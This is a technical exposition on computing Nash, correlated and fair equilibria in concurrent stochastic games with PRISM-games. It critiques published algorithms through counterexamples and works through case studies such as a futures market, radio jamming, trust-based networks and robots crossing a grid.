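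If the numbers are costs, such as energy or time, each player wants a low cost, and the rule selects the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call it a social cost Nash equilibrium. A program can find it by negating the numbers, finding a social welfare equilibrium and negating the resulting payoffs. If the stag hunt's payoffs were costs, player 1 would not cooperate, the coalition would play b₂, and the costs would be (2, 0).

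In games with several states, the model checker looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are equilibria from every state, including states that play would not normally reach. This rules out threats that a player would have no reason to carry out.

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use ε-equilibria for goals without a round limit. When they wrote in 2020, it was not known whether exact equilibria always exist for such goals, but ε-equilibria exist for every ε > 0.

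If the thrower's goal is that the hider never gets home, the snowball game without slipping has no exact equilibrium, because no strategy of the hider attains the value of 1. But if the hider runs with probability ε in every round, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

### Equilibrium formulas

The new formulas have the form

⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max≥x (P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]).

The formula is true in a state if C and C′ have a subgame-perfect social welfare equilibrium in which the probabilities of ψ₁ and ψ₂ add up to at least x. Coalition C wants ψ₁, and C′, which contains all the other players, wants ψ₂. Later work by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, allows more than two coalitions. Writing "min" instead of "max" selects a social cost equilibrium, and both P operators can be replaced by reward operators.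 For the two robots from the earlier examples,

⟨⟨rbt₁:rbt₂⟩⟩max≥2 (P[F goal₁] + P[¬crash U≤10 goal₂])

means that in some equilibrium both robots succeed with probability 1, with robot 2 arriving within ten steps and without crashing first. With a threshold below 2, the formula reveals less about each robot. A sum of 1 could mean that both succeed half the time, or that one always succeeds and the other never does. The query

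⟨⟨rbt₁:rbt₂⟩⟩min=? (R{steps}[F goal₁] + R{steps}[F goal₂])

returns the total expected number of steps when each robot wants to keep its own number small.

The best equilibrium can have a smaller sum than a profile that is not an equilibrium. Suppose the two users who share a radio channel each have enough energy for one transmission. A user who transmits alone succeeds, and if both transmit at once, both succeed with probability q. If each user only wants to get a message through eventually, one user waits for the other in the best equilibria, and the sum is 2. If each wants to be among the first to succeed, the only social welfare equilibrium is for both to transmit immediately, and the sum is 2q, which is 0.6 when q = 0.3. The sum would be 1 if one user gave way, but that user would then gain by transmitting too.

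### Solving a bimatrix game

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two players' payoff tables, x the row player's mixture and y the column player's. Then x and y form an equilibrium with payoffs u and v if these conditions hold:

- (Z₁y)ᵢ ≤ u and xᵢ · (u − (Z₁y)ᵢ) = 0 for every row i,
- (xᵀZ₂)ⱼ ≤ v and yⱼ · (v − (xᵀZ₂)ⱼ) = 0 for every column j.

The inequalities ensure that no action gives a player more than the equilibrium payoff. The equations, called complementarity conditions, ensure that any action giving less has probability 0. These conditions multiply unknowns together, so one linear program is no longer enough.

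The method of labelled polytopes avoids these products. Every action of either player has a label, and a mixture has the label of

- each of the player's own actions that it never uses, and
- each of the other player's actions that is a best response to it.

The mixtures with a given label form a polytope, a region with flat sides. A pair of mixtures is an equilibrium exactly when the two together have all the labels, because then every action is either unused or a best response.

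In the stag hunt, player 1's mixture has these labels:

| Probability of a₁ | Labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | a₁, b₀ |
| between 0 and 4/9 | b₀ |
| 4/9 | b₀, b₂ |
| between 4/9 and 1 | b₂ |
| 1 | a₀, b₂ |

The label b₁ never appears. For b₁ to be at least as good as b₀, player 1 would have to cooperate with probability at least 1/2, but for it to be at least as good as b₂, the probability could be at most 2/5. The coalition's mixture must therefore supply the label b₁ by never using that action, as Santos points out. This leaves mixtures of b₀ and b₂:

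| Probability of b₂ | Labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | a₀, b₁, b₂ |
| between 0 and 1/3 | a₀, b₁ |
| 1/3 | a₀, a₁, b₁ |
| between 1/3 and 1 | a₁, b₁ |
| 1 | a₁, b₀, b₁ |

Only three combinations have all five labels, and these are the equilibria: the two first rows, the two middle rows and the two last rows.

PRISM-games uses an SMT solver for this problem, a program that searches for numbers satisfying arithmetic constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not". In Santos's encoding, each label has two true-or-false variables, one for each player's mixture, and at least one must be true. Each inequality that defines a label's region involves only one player's mixture, so it is linear.

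The solver may return any equilibrium, such as one with payoffs (2, 4) in the stag hunt, even if a better one exists. The program therefore adds a constraint that excludes the combination of actions used in that equilibrium and runs the solver again. It repeats this until no solution is left, then compares the sums of the players' payoffs. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions.

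### Why deleting actions is risky

Deleting a dominated action never changes the value of a matrix game. In a bimatrix game, however, the deleted action may have been better for the other player. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give this example:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **a₂** | 1, 4 | 0, 4 |

Neither player's choice affects their own payoff, so every profile is an equilibrium. The best is a₂ with b₁, whose payoffs sum to 5. Deleting a₂ because a₁ is just as good for player 1 would reduce the best sum to 3. No equilibrium uses an action that is strictly worse than another in every column or row, so deleting such an action is safe.

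Indifference causes another difficulty. Santos states that when a player is indifferent between actions, some choice without randomisation by that player always achieves the best equilibrium payoffs. The following game is a counterexample:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **a₂** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

If player 1 plays a₂ with positive probability, player 2's only best response is b₂, and then player 1 prefers a₁. So player 1 always plays a₁ in equilibrium, which leaves player 2 indifferent between b₁ and b₂. Player 2 can play b₁ with probability at most 1/2, since otherwise player 1 would switch to a₂. At 1/2, the payoffs are (1.5, 1), with a sum of 2.5. Without randomisation, the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₂), whose sum is 2. A program that keeps only one equilibrium for each combination of used actions could also miss the one with the highest sum, because all the equilibria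 where b₁ has probability above 0 and up to 1/2 use the same actions.

### Value iteration with two goals

Value iteration now stores a pair of numbers for each state, one for each player. In every sweep, the program builds two payoff tables from the successors' pairs, finds a social welfare equilibrium of the resulting bimatrix game, and stores the equilibrium's payoffs. If both goals have a round limit, this procedure is backward induction. If only one does, the program adds a round counter to the states and then treats both goals as unlimited.

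Santos works through a version of matching pennies in which the winner of each round gets 1 and the game ends after each round with probability p. Both players always toss a fair coin, so each player's estimate follows the rule

v → 1/2 + (1 − p)v.

With p = 1/2, the estimates are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. They approach 1 for each player, or 1/(2p) in general.

Once one player's payoff can no longer change, for example because player 1 has reached the goal, the program switches to a simpler problem. In the best equilibrium, both players then work towards player 2's goal, so the program solves an MDP to find player 2's highest possible probability or reward. The synthesised strategies need one bit of memory to record the switch, because play may return to a state it visited before. This method relies on a robot that has finished its own task to help the other, which a real robot may not do.

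Before the switch, the players still act in their own interest. In an example from Santos's thesis, player 2 can go straight to its own goal, which ends the game, or first take play through player 1's goal. After this detour, play continues to player 2's goal with some probability, say 0.9, and otherwise ends. Player 2 does better by going straight, where it succeeds with probability 1, so the detour is not an equilibrium and the only equilibrium payoffs are 0 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Santos, however, treats the detour as the best equilibrium, with a sum of 1.9.

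When several equilibria have the same largest sum, PRISM-games chooses the one that is best for player 1. This choice doesn't affect the sum in that state, but it can affect the sums in earlier states. Suppose a state has two equilibria tied for the largest sum, with payoffs (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). In an earlier state, player 1 chooses between moving to that state and taking an exit worth (0.5, 0.9). PRISM-games assigns (0.75, 0.25) to the later state, so player 1 moves there and the sum is 1. With the other equilibrium, player 1 would take the exit and the sum would be 1.4. Both profiles are subgame-perfect, but PRISM-games returns the one with the smaller sum.

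Even without ties, backward induction may find a subgame-perfect equilibrium that doesn't have the largest sum, because a worse equilibrium in a later round can serve as a threat. Suppose the stag hunt follows a round in which both sides get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that side gets 0 and the other gets 4. Backward induction assigns (6, 9) to the hunt whatever happened in the first round, so both sides cheat in that round and the total is 17. If they instead agree to hunt together only if both cooperated in the first round, and otherwise not to cooperate in the hunt, neither side gains by cheating and the total is 21.

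The program tests for convergence by comparing the sums from successive sweeps, because the best pair may not be unique. As in the zero-sum case, a small change doesn't guarantee a small error. The estimates can also fall. Suppose player 1 chooses between an immediate exit worth (0.5, 0.9) and a route that takes one round longer and is worth (0.6, 0.1). In the first sweep, the longer route still counts as (0, 0), so player 1 takes the exit and the sum is 1.4. In the second sweep, player 1 takes the longer route and the sum falls to 0.7. The estimates are therefore no longer lower bounds, and stopping early can make a formula with a ≥ bound look true when it is false.

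### When play never settles

Kwiatkowska and colleagues assume that, whatever strategies the players use, play reaches with probability 1 a point where continuing cannot change the outcome of either goal. For expected rewards, play must reach both targets with probability 1. For probabilities, each player must either succeed or lose all chance of success. The paper's formal condition is stricter. For a goal F φ, it would require play to reach φ with probability 1, so there would be no need to compute the probability.

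The snowball game violates the assumption because the players can hide and wait forever. The paper's counterexample for probabilities has two states. Player 1 can stop in the first state or pass to the second, where player 2 can stop or pass back. Stopping gives players 1 and 2 probabilities of (1/4, 3/4) in the first state and (3/4, 1/4) in the second, so each player wants the other to stop.

| Sweep | First state | Second state |
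|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/4, 3/4) | (3/4, 1/4) |
| 2 | (3/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 3/4) |
| 3 | (1/4, 3/4) | (3/4, 1/4) |

The pairs keep swapping, but their sum is always 1, so the convergence test would end the iteration after the second sweep. In the strategies from the first sweep, both players stop, but each would gain by passing and letting the other stop. In those from the second sweep, both players always pass, and neither ever reaches a goal. In a true equilibrium without randomisation, one player always stops and the other always passes, so both states have the same pair.

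The counterexample for rewards has the same structure, with payoffs of (1/3, 1) for stopping in the first state and (2, 1/3) in the second. The sum in each state also alternates between 4/3 and 7/3, so the program never stops.

Graph algorithms can check the assumption in advance. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the assumption did not limit their case studies, although they modified some earlier models to satisfy it.

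### Is the result close to an equilibrium?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues state as a theorem that, for every ε > 0, the strategies obtained after enough sweeps form a subgame-perfect social welfare ε-equilibrium. The argument that no player can gain more than ε goes as follows:

1. Running n sweeps is the same as backward induction on a game that ends after n rounds. The choices from all the sweeps together form an exact equilibrium of this shortened game.
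2. Since play always settles, the chance that a goal is still undecided after n rounds tends to 0, and a single bound covers all strategies. For large n, shortening the game therefore changes the expected payoffs by at most ε/2.
3. The final strategies, which use only the choices from the last sweep, earn within ε/2 of the equilibrium payoffs in the shortened game.
4. Deviating gains nothing in the shortened game. With the errors from steps 2 and 3, it can gain at most ε in the full game.

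Step 3 relies on the choices converging over successive sweeps. The paper's justification is that the shortened games converge to the full game. However, equilibria can fail to converge even when the games do, as the following example shows.

Player 1 chooses between routes A and B, and player 2 has no choices. On route B, nothing happens in the first round. In the second round, player 1 succeeds with probability 3/8, fails with probability 3/8, and otherwise starts the route again. Route A has an extra round at the start, in which player 1 succeeds with probability 1/4, fails with probability 1/4, and otherwise continues as on route B. Player 1 eventually succeeds with probability 1/2 on either route, but the route with the higher estimate keeps alternating.

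| Rounds left after choosing | Route A | Route B | Player 1 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | B |
| 3 | 7/16 | 3/8 | A |
| 4 | 7/16 | 15/32 | B |

Suppose that when play ends, player 2 succeeds with probability 0.9 on route A and 0.1 on route B. The sum then alternates forever between values close to 1.4 and 0.6, even though every play ends with probability 1. The best equilibrium has a sum of 1.4, since player 1 is indifferent in the full game.

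The strategies from a single sweep may not be close to an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 first decides whether to enter this game or accept a guaranteed 0.5. In the last sweep, player 2 may enter because player 1 chose route A in the previous sweep, even though player 1 now chooses route B. Player 2 then succeeds with probability 0.1 and would gain 0.4 by not entering. The convergence test never passes in this example, so the program keeps running instead of returning these strategies.

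As in zero-sum games, the players can instead use the choices from all the sweeps in reverse order, which avoids step 3. By steps 1 and 2, this gives an ε-equilibrium from the initial state. But the strategies are not subgame-perfect, because they guarantee nothing in states reached after the stored choices run out.

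## Can equilibria be found for many players, or more cheaply?

Splitting the players into two coalitions assumes that everyone on one side shares a goal and will cooperate to reach it. In 2020, Kwiatkowska and colleagues studied equilibria between any number of coalitions and used a public good game to show how much this assumption can matter. Three players each have €10 and can invest none, half or all of it. The total invested is multiplied by a factor f, and the players share the result equally.

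Each euro invested returns f/3 euros to the player who invested it, so with f = 2 investing loses money, and in the only equilibrium nobody invests. If players 2 and 3 form a coalition, each euro they invest returns 2f/3 euros to the coalition. With f = 2 that is 4/3 euros, so the coalition invests everything. An analysis with two coalitions would therefore predict investments that three independent players would not make.

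When f = 3, every profile is an equilibrium, because each euro a player invests returns exactly one euro to that player. Kwiatkowska and colleagues count only two equilibria, one where nobody invests and one where everyone invests everything. They are right that the second is the best equilibrium, with each player gaining €20.

### Why a third player makes the problem harder

Suppose some robots are waiting at a closed gate. Any robot that opens it loses 1, but if at least one does, every robot gains 2. With two robots, a robot gets 1 if it opens the gate and 2(1 − x) on average if it leaves it alone, where x is the probability that the other robot leaves it alone. A robot randomises only if these payoffs are equal, so x = 1/2.

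With three robots, a robot that leaves the gate alone earns 2(1 − xy), where x and y are the other two robots' probabilities of leaving it alone. If all three randomise, any two robots' probabilities must multiply to 1/2, so each robot leaves the gate alone with probability 1/√2, or about 0.707.

With two players, an action's payoff is a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities, so the regions in the labelled-polytope method have flat sides. With three players, the payoff contains products of the two opponents' probabilities, so the regions can have curved sides. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, but some such games with more players have only irrational equilibria, as Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025) recall in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*.

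For three or more coalitions, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use support enumeration. A support specifies which actions each player uses with positive probability. For each support, the program looks for probabilities under which, as in a bimatrix game, every action a player uses earns that player at least as much as any other action would. Among the solutions, it looks for one with the largest sum of payoffs. This optimisation problem is nonlinear because the expected payoffs contain products of different players' probabilities.

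A player with m actions has 2ᵐ − 1 possible sets of used actions, and a support consists of one such set for each player. Each robot has two actions, so the game with three robots has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 supports. Seven of them contain an equilibrium. In three of these, a single robot opens the gate and the payoffs sum to 5. In another three, one robot never opens it, the other two each open it with probability 1/2, and the payoffs sum to 3.5. In the last, all three randomise and the payoffs sum to 3.

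A game with three players and five actions each has 29,791 supports. Kwiatkowska and colleagues first give each support to the SMT solver Z3 for 20 milliseconds and discard it if Z3 proves that it contains no equilibrium. They pass the rest to IPOPT, a nonlinear optimiser. In a randomly generated majority voting game of this size, Z3 ruled out 26,250 supports and IPOPT needed 336.5 seconds for the others. In a game with random payoffs correlated between players, Z3 ruled out fewer than half, and IPOPT needed 5,801 seconds. Value iteration may have to solve such a game for every state in every sweep.

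IPOPT searches for local optima, so if a support contains several equilibria, it may not return the best one.

Removing strictly dominated actions first can avoid most of this work. In the paper's three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns between 1 and 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, so removing cooperation leaves only one support to check.

### When one player has finished

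With two coalitions, one that has reached its goal can help the other. With three, it could help either of the others, and merging it with one of them would give that one an advantage. The program therefore keeps the finished coalition in the game with a fixed payoff. For probabilities, this payoff is 1 if the coalition succeeded and 0 if it no longer can. A finished coalition is indifferent between its actions, so the search for the largest sum of payoffs determines which ones it takes.

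The values in a state now depend on which coalitions have succeeded, which have failed and which are still undecided. With three coalitions, each state can have up to 27 such combinations.

The largest model in the 2020 experiments was of Aloha, a protocol in which users share a channel and wait a random time after a failed transmission. With four users, it had 1,472,612 states and took 819 seconds to check. A public good game with five players took 2,291 seconds, although it had only 59,294 states, because each player had three choices instead of two.

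Another model was of a protocol for sharing a secret among three agents, who need all three shares to read it. In each round, each agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, and should send its share to the others on heads. Each agent wants to learn the secret and prefers that the others don't. If one agent is free to cheat and the other two follow the protocol, cheating benefits that agent if α is at least 0.5, which agrees with an earlier theoretical result. If one of the other two is faulty, the threshold falls to 0.4. Checking the model took 0.6 seconds with one agent free to cheat and 96 seconds with three.

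### Correlated equilibria

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, avoid the products by using correlated equilibria. In these, a device draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and shows each player only their own action. No player can gain by deviating from their assigned action if the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the device draws each player's action independently.

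For example, suppose two phones each transmit at low or high power. High power improves a phone's own signal but interferes with the other's.

| | low | high |
|---|---|---|
| **low** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **high** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one phone uses high power and the other low, and the payoffs sum to 9. In the third, each phone uses low power with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3, so the sum is about 9.33.

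To find the best correlated equilibrium, let p_LH be the probability that the device suggests low power to phone 1 and high power to phone 2, and define p_LL, p_HL and p_HH in the same way. Then maximise 12p_LL + 9p_LH + 9p_HL subject to

- 2p_LH ≥ p_LL (phone 1 obeys "low"),
- p_HL ≥ 2p_HH (phone 1 obeys "high"),
- 2p_HL ≥ p_LL (phone 2 obeys "low"),
- p_LH ≥ 2p_HH (phone 2 obeys "high"),
- p_LL + p_LH + p_HL + p_HH = 1, with no probability negative.

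The first constraint compares phone 1's options after the suggestion "low". Obeying contributes 6p_LL + 2p_LH to its expected payoff, and switching to high power would contribute 7p_LL. The other three constraints come from the same comparison.

Adding the two "low" constraints gives p_LL ≤ p_LH + p_HL, so p_LL can be at most 1/2. The best solution is p_LL = 1/2, p_LH = p_HL = 1/4 and p_HH = 0. Each phone then earns 5.25, for a total of 10.5, which is higher than the total in any Nash equilibrium.

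Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the signals public, but their definition gives each player a separate one, and in this example the signals must stay private. When a phone receives "low", the probability that the other also received "low" is 2/3, and its expected payoff is 14/3 at either power level. If it could see that the other had received "low", it would switch to high power and get 7 instead of 6. If both phones saw the whole signal, the device could only choose between Nash equilibria, and the sum of the phones' expected payoffs could not exceed 9.33.

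### Why the linear program is easier

The unknowns are now the probabilities of joint actions, so the constraints contain no products. A Nash equilibrium would also require the phones to randomise independently, which adds the condition p_LL · p_HH = p_LH · p_HL. The solution above violates this condition because the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/16.

Correlated equilibria do not require players to randomise independently, so any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one. The set is a polytope, and a linear program can find the best equilibrium in polynomial time. Nash equilibria can be isolated points with different supports, so the model checker has to find them all to choose the best. Finding even one is PPAD-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems.

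The linear program still grows quickly with the number of players because it has one variable for each joint action. Eight players with three actions each have 6,561 joint actions.

### The fairest equilibrium

The equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs may heavily favour some players, so the others may be reluctant to accept it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore offer social fairness as a second criterion, which selects an equilibrium with the smallest difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

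In their example, three cars meet at an intersection. Cars 1 and 3 can cross together, but car 2 would hit either of them. A car gets 5 for crossing safely and −5 for waiting, or −10 if all three wait. Cars in an accident get −100 or −1,000.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum (Nash and correlated) | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Fairest correlated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairest Nash | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 |

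In the fairest correlated equilibrium, a fair coin decides whether car 2 crosses or the other two do. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, car 1 always waits and the other two nearly always wait. Compared with this Nash equilibrium, every car would be better off in either of the two equilibria the coin chooses between, even the one that favours other cars. Fairness here depends only on the differences between the cars' payoffs, so the fairest equilibrium can be bad for everyone.

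Choosing the fairest equilibrium in each state can also give an unfair total. Suppose player 1 receives 1 and player 2 receives 0 in the first round, and in the second round the players receive a reward only if they choose the same option. One option gives (2, 2) and the other gives (1, 2). The program ignores past rewards, so it selects the first option and the totals are (3, 2). With the second option, the totals would be (2, 2).

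An ordinary linear program can find the fairest correlated equilibrium. Add two variables s and t, require s ≤ uᵢ ≤ t for every player's expected payoff uᵢ, and minimise t − s. Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead define the largest and smallest payoffs with "if–then" conditions. These don't fit directly into a linear program, and *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-Based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason why only Z3 can solve the problem. Without these conditions, a faster solver could handle it.

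### How much time does it save?

The 2022 experiments on randomly generated one-shot games had a limit of 30 minutes. Times are in seconds.

| Players and actions | Supports | Best Nash | Best correlated | Fairest correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 4 actions (majority voting) | 3,375 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 3 players, 4 actions (correlated payoffs) | 3,375 | 598.5 | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| 8 players, 3 actions | 5,764,801 | over 1,800 | 22.8 | over 1,800 |
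| 10 players, 2 actions | 59,049 | over 1,800 | 1.2 | over 1,800 |

The savings are smaller but still large in games with many states, where the time limit was two hours. A dash means the paper gives no time.

| Model | Players | States | Best Nash | Best correlated | Fairest correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 3 | 16,202 | 27.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Public good | 4 | 391,961 | 71.9 | 35.3 | – |
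| Aloha | 3 | 107,799 | – | 80.1 | 114.6 |
| Aloha | 4 | 68,689 | 1,042.9 | 58.8 | – |
| Aloha | 5 | 1,797,742 | – | 4,936.8 | over 7,200 |
| Investors | 3 | 83,081 | over 7,200 | 79.3 | 861.2 |

Correlated equilibria also improved some outcomes. In the public good game, coordination increased both the total and the individual players' capital. In a power control model with three phones, the signal determined which phone should try to raise its power next, which limited interference. In the Nash equilibrium, each phone had to choose independently at random.

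Choosing the fairest equilibrium often made the total only slightly worse. When the Aloha users wanted to minimise their expected sending times, the fairest correlated equilibrium gave them all the same time, and the total differed by less than 2% from that of the best equilibrium. At first, each user was equally likely to be told to send, and later those who had had fewer chances were more likely to be. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, computed only for two users, both sometimes sent at once and the total was noticeably worse.

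### Who sends the signals?

A correlated equilibrium needs a device that draws the suggestions from the agreed distribution and, in games like the one with the phones, keeps them private. In a game with many states, the device may have to send new suggestions in every round, so it must track the current state and reach every player in time. These requirements are hard to meet in a protocol like Aloha, which exists because its users have no central coordinator.

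Some correlated equilibria need less than this. In the best one for Aloha, the users take turns in a fixed order. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that this equilibrium splits into independent strategies, so it needs no signal. The cars need only a public coin toss, which a traffic light could provide, because both outcomes of the toss are Nash equilibria. But the phones need private signals to reach their sum of 10.5. An engineer should check which kind of signal a synthesised strategy uses before relying on its value.

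### Newer kinds of equilibrium

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* introduces robust Nash equilibria for two-player games whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in given intervals. These are strategy profiles that are equilibria for every allowed choice of the probabilities. Such a profile may not exist. Suppose player 1 chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and a route that succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and player 2 has no choices. The route is better at 0.6 but worse at 0.4, so no strategy is optimal in both cases. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss comes closest, since player 1 could then gain at most 0.05 by switching.

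The implementation in PRISM-games adds a third player, nature, which chooses the probabilities that minimise the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Every robust equilibrium corresponds to an equilibrium of this larger game, but not every equilibrium of the larger game corresponds to a robust one. The program therefore tests each candidate by computing the most that either of the original two players could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities.

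Rajasekaran and Vardi study how hard it is to check whether a proposed strategy profile is an equilibrium in games with a fixed number of rounds. They prove that this takes only polynomial memory for subgame-perfect equilibria but is EXPTIME-complete for Nash equilibria, even though subgame perfection is the stricter requirement. A program can check subgame perfection by testing separately, at each point in the game, whether a player can gain by changing a single choice. For a Nash equilibrium, it has to find each player's best overall deviation by working backwards through the rounds.

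Other work replaces the expected payoff. *Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) considers extreme pessimists, who judge a strategy by the worst payoff that has positive probability, and extreme optimists, who judge it by the best. For example, a pessimist would choose a certain $1 over a 1-in-40 chance of $40, and an optimist would take the gamble. Deciding whether there is an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is NP-complete for such players, and takes polynomial time if all are optimists. With expected payoffs, the same question is undecidable for ten or more players. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) also studies extreme pessimists and optimists, but both works cover only games in which players take turns.

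## What does modelling simultaneous choice reveal in practice?

Simultaneous choice makes a game harder to solve, so it is worth modelling only if it changes the answer. To find out when it does, Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled some systems as both turn-based and concurrent games. For other systems, they compared worst-case play with equilibria.

### Investors in a futures market

According to PRISM, the futures market comes from work by McIver and Morgan, who used it to illustrate a logic. An investor can reserve shares on the first day of any month and sell them a month later at that day's price. The market can bar investment in some months to keep the investor's profit low, but not in the first month or in two months running. In PRISM's *futures market investor*, the shares start at 5 and move up or down by 1 each month, under a cap that starts at 10 and falls by 1 with probability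 1/2 each month.

In the turn-based version, the investor decides first and the market responds. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues made the two decisions simultaneous, the investor gained nothing. They explain that both players have the same information, so the market can predict when investing is optimal. This can't be the whole reason, because the players in matching pennies also have the same information, and hiding the choice matters there. The matrix game gives a better one:

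| | bar | don't bar |
|---|---|---|
| **invest** | y | x |
| **wait** | y | z |

A barred investor ends up in the same position whether or not they tried to invest, so both entries in the first column are the same. The row with the larger of x and z is therefore at least as good as the other whatever the market does. The investor does not need to randomise and loses nothing if the market sees the decision.

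A second investor changes this, because both earn less if they cash in during the same month. To find what the first investor can guarantee, the model checker treats the second investor and the market as one opponent. In the turn-based model, the market decides which investor moves first, so the second investor can wait for the first one's decision and copy it. Over three months, the first investor's best strategy in this model is to invest immediately, which guarantees an expected profit of 3.75. In the concurrent model, the randomised strategy described earlier, which invests in the first month with probability about 0.49, guarantees about 4.33.

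A simplified version without the market shows where the gain comes from. Suppose there are two months in which to invest, and an investor earns 5 by cashing in alone but 3.75 by cashing in with the rival.

| | rival invests now | rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **invest now** | 3.75 | 5 |
| **wait** | 5 | 3.75 |

A rival who sees the decision can always limit the investor's profit to 3.75. If the decisions are simultaneous, the investor can toss a coin, and the rival matches the choice only half the time. The expected profit rises to 4.375, close to the figure for the full model.

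When the two investors cooperate to maximise the first one's profit, the turn-based and concurrent models give the same result, because the second investor only has to avoid interfering. When they maximise their combined profit, they do better in the concurrent model if they have enough months. The market may know that this is a good month for one of them to invest, but it doesn't know which one will, so it may bar the wrong investor.

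Kwiatkowska and colleagues also replaced the hostile market with one that bars each investor with probability 0.1 or 0.5, and computed equilibria between the investors. Both investors profited more when they had more time and the market barred them less often. In one variant, the first investor earned extra by cashing in early and the second by cashing in late. The first tried to invest in the first month. The second waited until the shares became more likely to fall or only two months remained, so it could try once more if barred.

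The exact profits depend on the chosen share movements and the penalty for cashing in together, so they are not forecasts for a real market. The explanation for the gain applies more widely, because it requires only that a rival wants to copy a decision and can't see it in time.

### Jamming and intrusion detection

In two of the security models, the game would be trivial if the players took turns. The radio model, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues took from earlier work, has several channels, each idle or occupied, whose states change at random between time slots. In each slot, a user picks a channel to send a message on and an attacker picks one to jam. The user wants at least half the messages to get through. An attacker who could see the user's choice would jam that channel.

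For example, suppose there are two channels, both always idle, and four slots. If the attacker moves second, no message gets through. If the choices are simultaneous and the user picks channels at random, each message gets through with probability 1/2, and at least two of the four get through with probability 11/16. The attacker can keep the user from doing better than 11/16 by also choosing at random.

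The intrusion detection model has the same structure. In each round, the defender chooses a library of detection methods and the attacker chooses an attack. Each library detects only some attacks, and undetected attacks cause different amounts of damage. The model checker computes a randomised policy that minimises the expected total damage over a given number of rounds. An attacker who knew the library in advance would choose an attack it can't detect, so the policy's guarantee depends on keeping each random draw secret.

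### Services without payment

In a user-centric network, users provide services to each other, such as internet access. Providers keep a trust score for each customer and charge less to customers with higher scores. In *Strategic Analysis of Trust Models for User-Centric Networks* (2013), Kwiatkowska, Parker and Simaitis found risks in this mechanism using a turn-based model, in which a user has to finish dealing with one provider before approaching another. The concurrent model lets the user deal with three providers at once.

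PRISM's *Trust Models for User-Centric Networks* gives the rules. Each provider starts with a trust score of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Paying raises the score by 1, and failing to pay lowers it by 1 or 2 or resets it to 0, depending on the version. A provider calculates

0.8 · (its own score) + 0.2 · (the average score reported by the others),

rounds the result down, and refuses the request if it is below 5. It also cancels 5% of the requests that it would otherwise accept.

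Suppose a user wants three services, and each missed payment lowers the unpaid provider's score for the user by one point. In the turn-based model, a user who doesn't pay the first provider lowers that provider's score from 5 to 4. The other two providers then calculate 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 4.5 = 4.9, which rounds down to 4, so all three refuse further requests. The user does better by paying for the first service and not for the other two. In the concurrent model, the user can request all three services while every score is still 5 and, unless a provider cancels, receive them all without paying.

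Kwiatkowska and colleagues found the same pattern for larger numbers of services. The user obtained more unpaid services in the concurrent model because the providers had not yet warned each other. Harsher penalties reduced the number. The user gains here by making overlapping requests, not by hiding a choice as in the futures market. A designer could remove this advantage by allowing each user only one open request at a time, although this would also slow down honest users.

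### Robots crossing a grid

Two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each wants to reach the other's corner. In each round, both move one square horizontally, vertically or diagonally towards their goals. With probability q = 0.25, a robot goes in one of the two neighbouring directions instead. The robots crash if they land on the same square.

If robot 2 tries to stop robot 1, the probability with which robot 1 can guarantee reaching its goal without crashing is as follows.

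| Side of the grid | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9116 |
| 10 | 0.9392 |
| 20 | 0.9581 |

A larger grid gives robot 1 more room to avoid the other robot. According to PRISM's *Robot Coordination*, the guarantee falls as movement errors become more common, but on larger grids it rises again at higher error rates because the hostile robot also loses control. The model lets the hostile robot choose only moves towards its own goal, so the figures don't cover an attacker that can turn round and chase robot 1.

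Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that if both robots want to reach their goals, each can do so with probability 1 on every grid of side 4 or more. On grids with an even side, the probability is exactly 1. Both robots can move vertically until they have exchanged rows. An error shifts a robot sideways, but the robot still moves the same number of rows, so the two are never in the same row. Robot 1 then stays in the top two rows and robot 2 in the bottom two while they move sideways to their goals.

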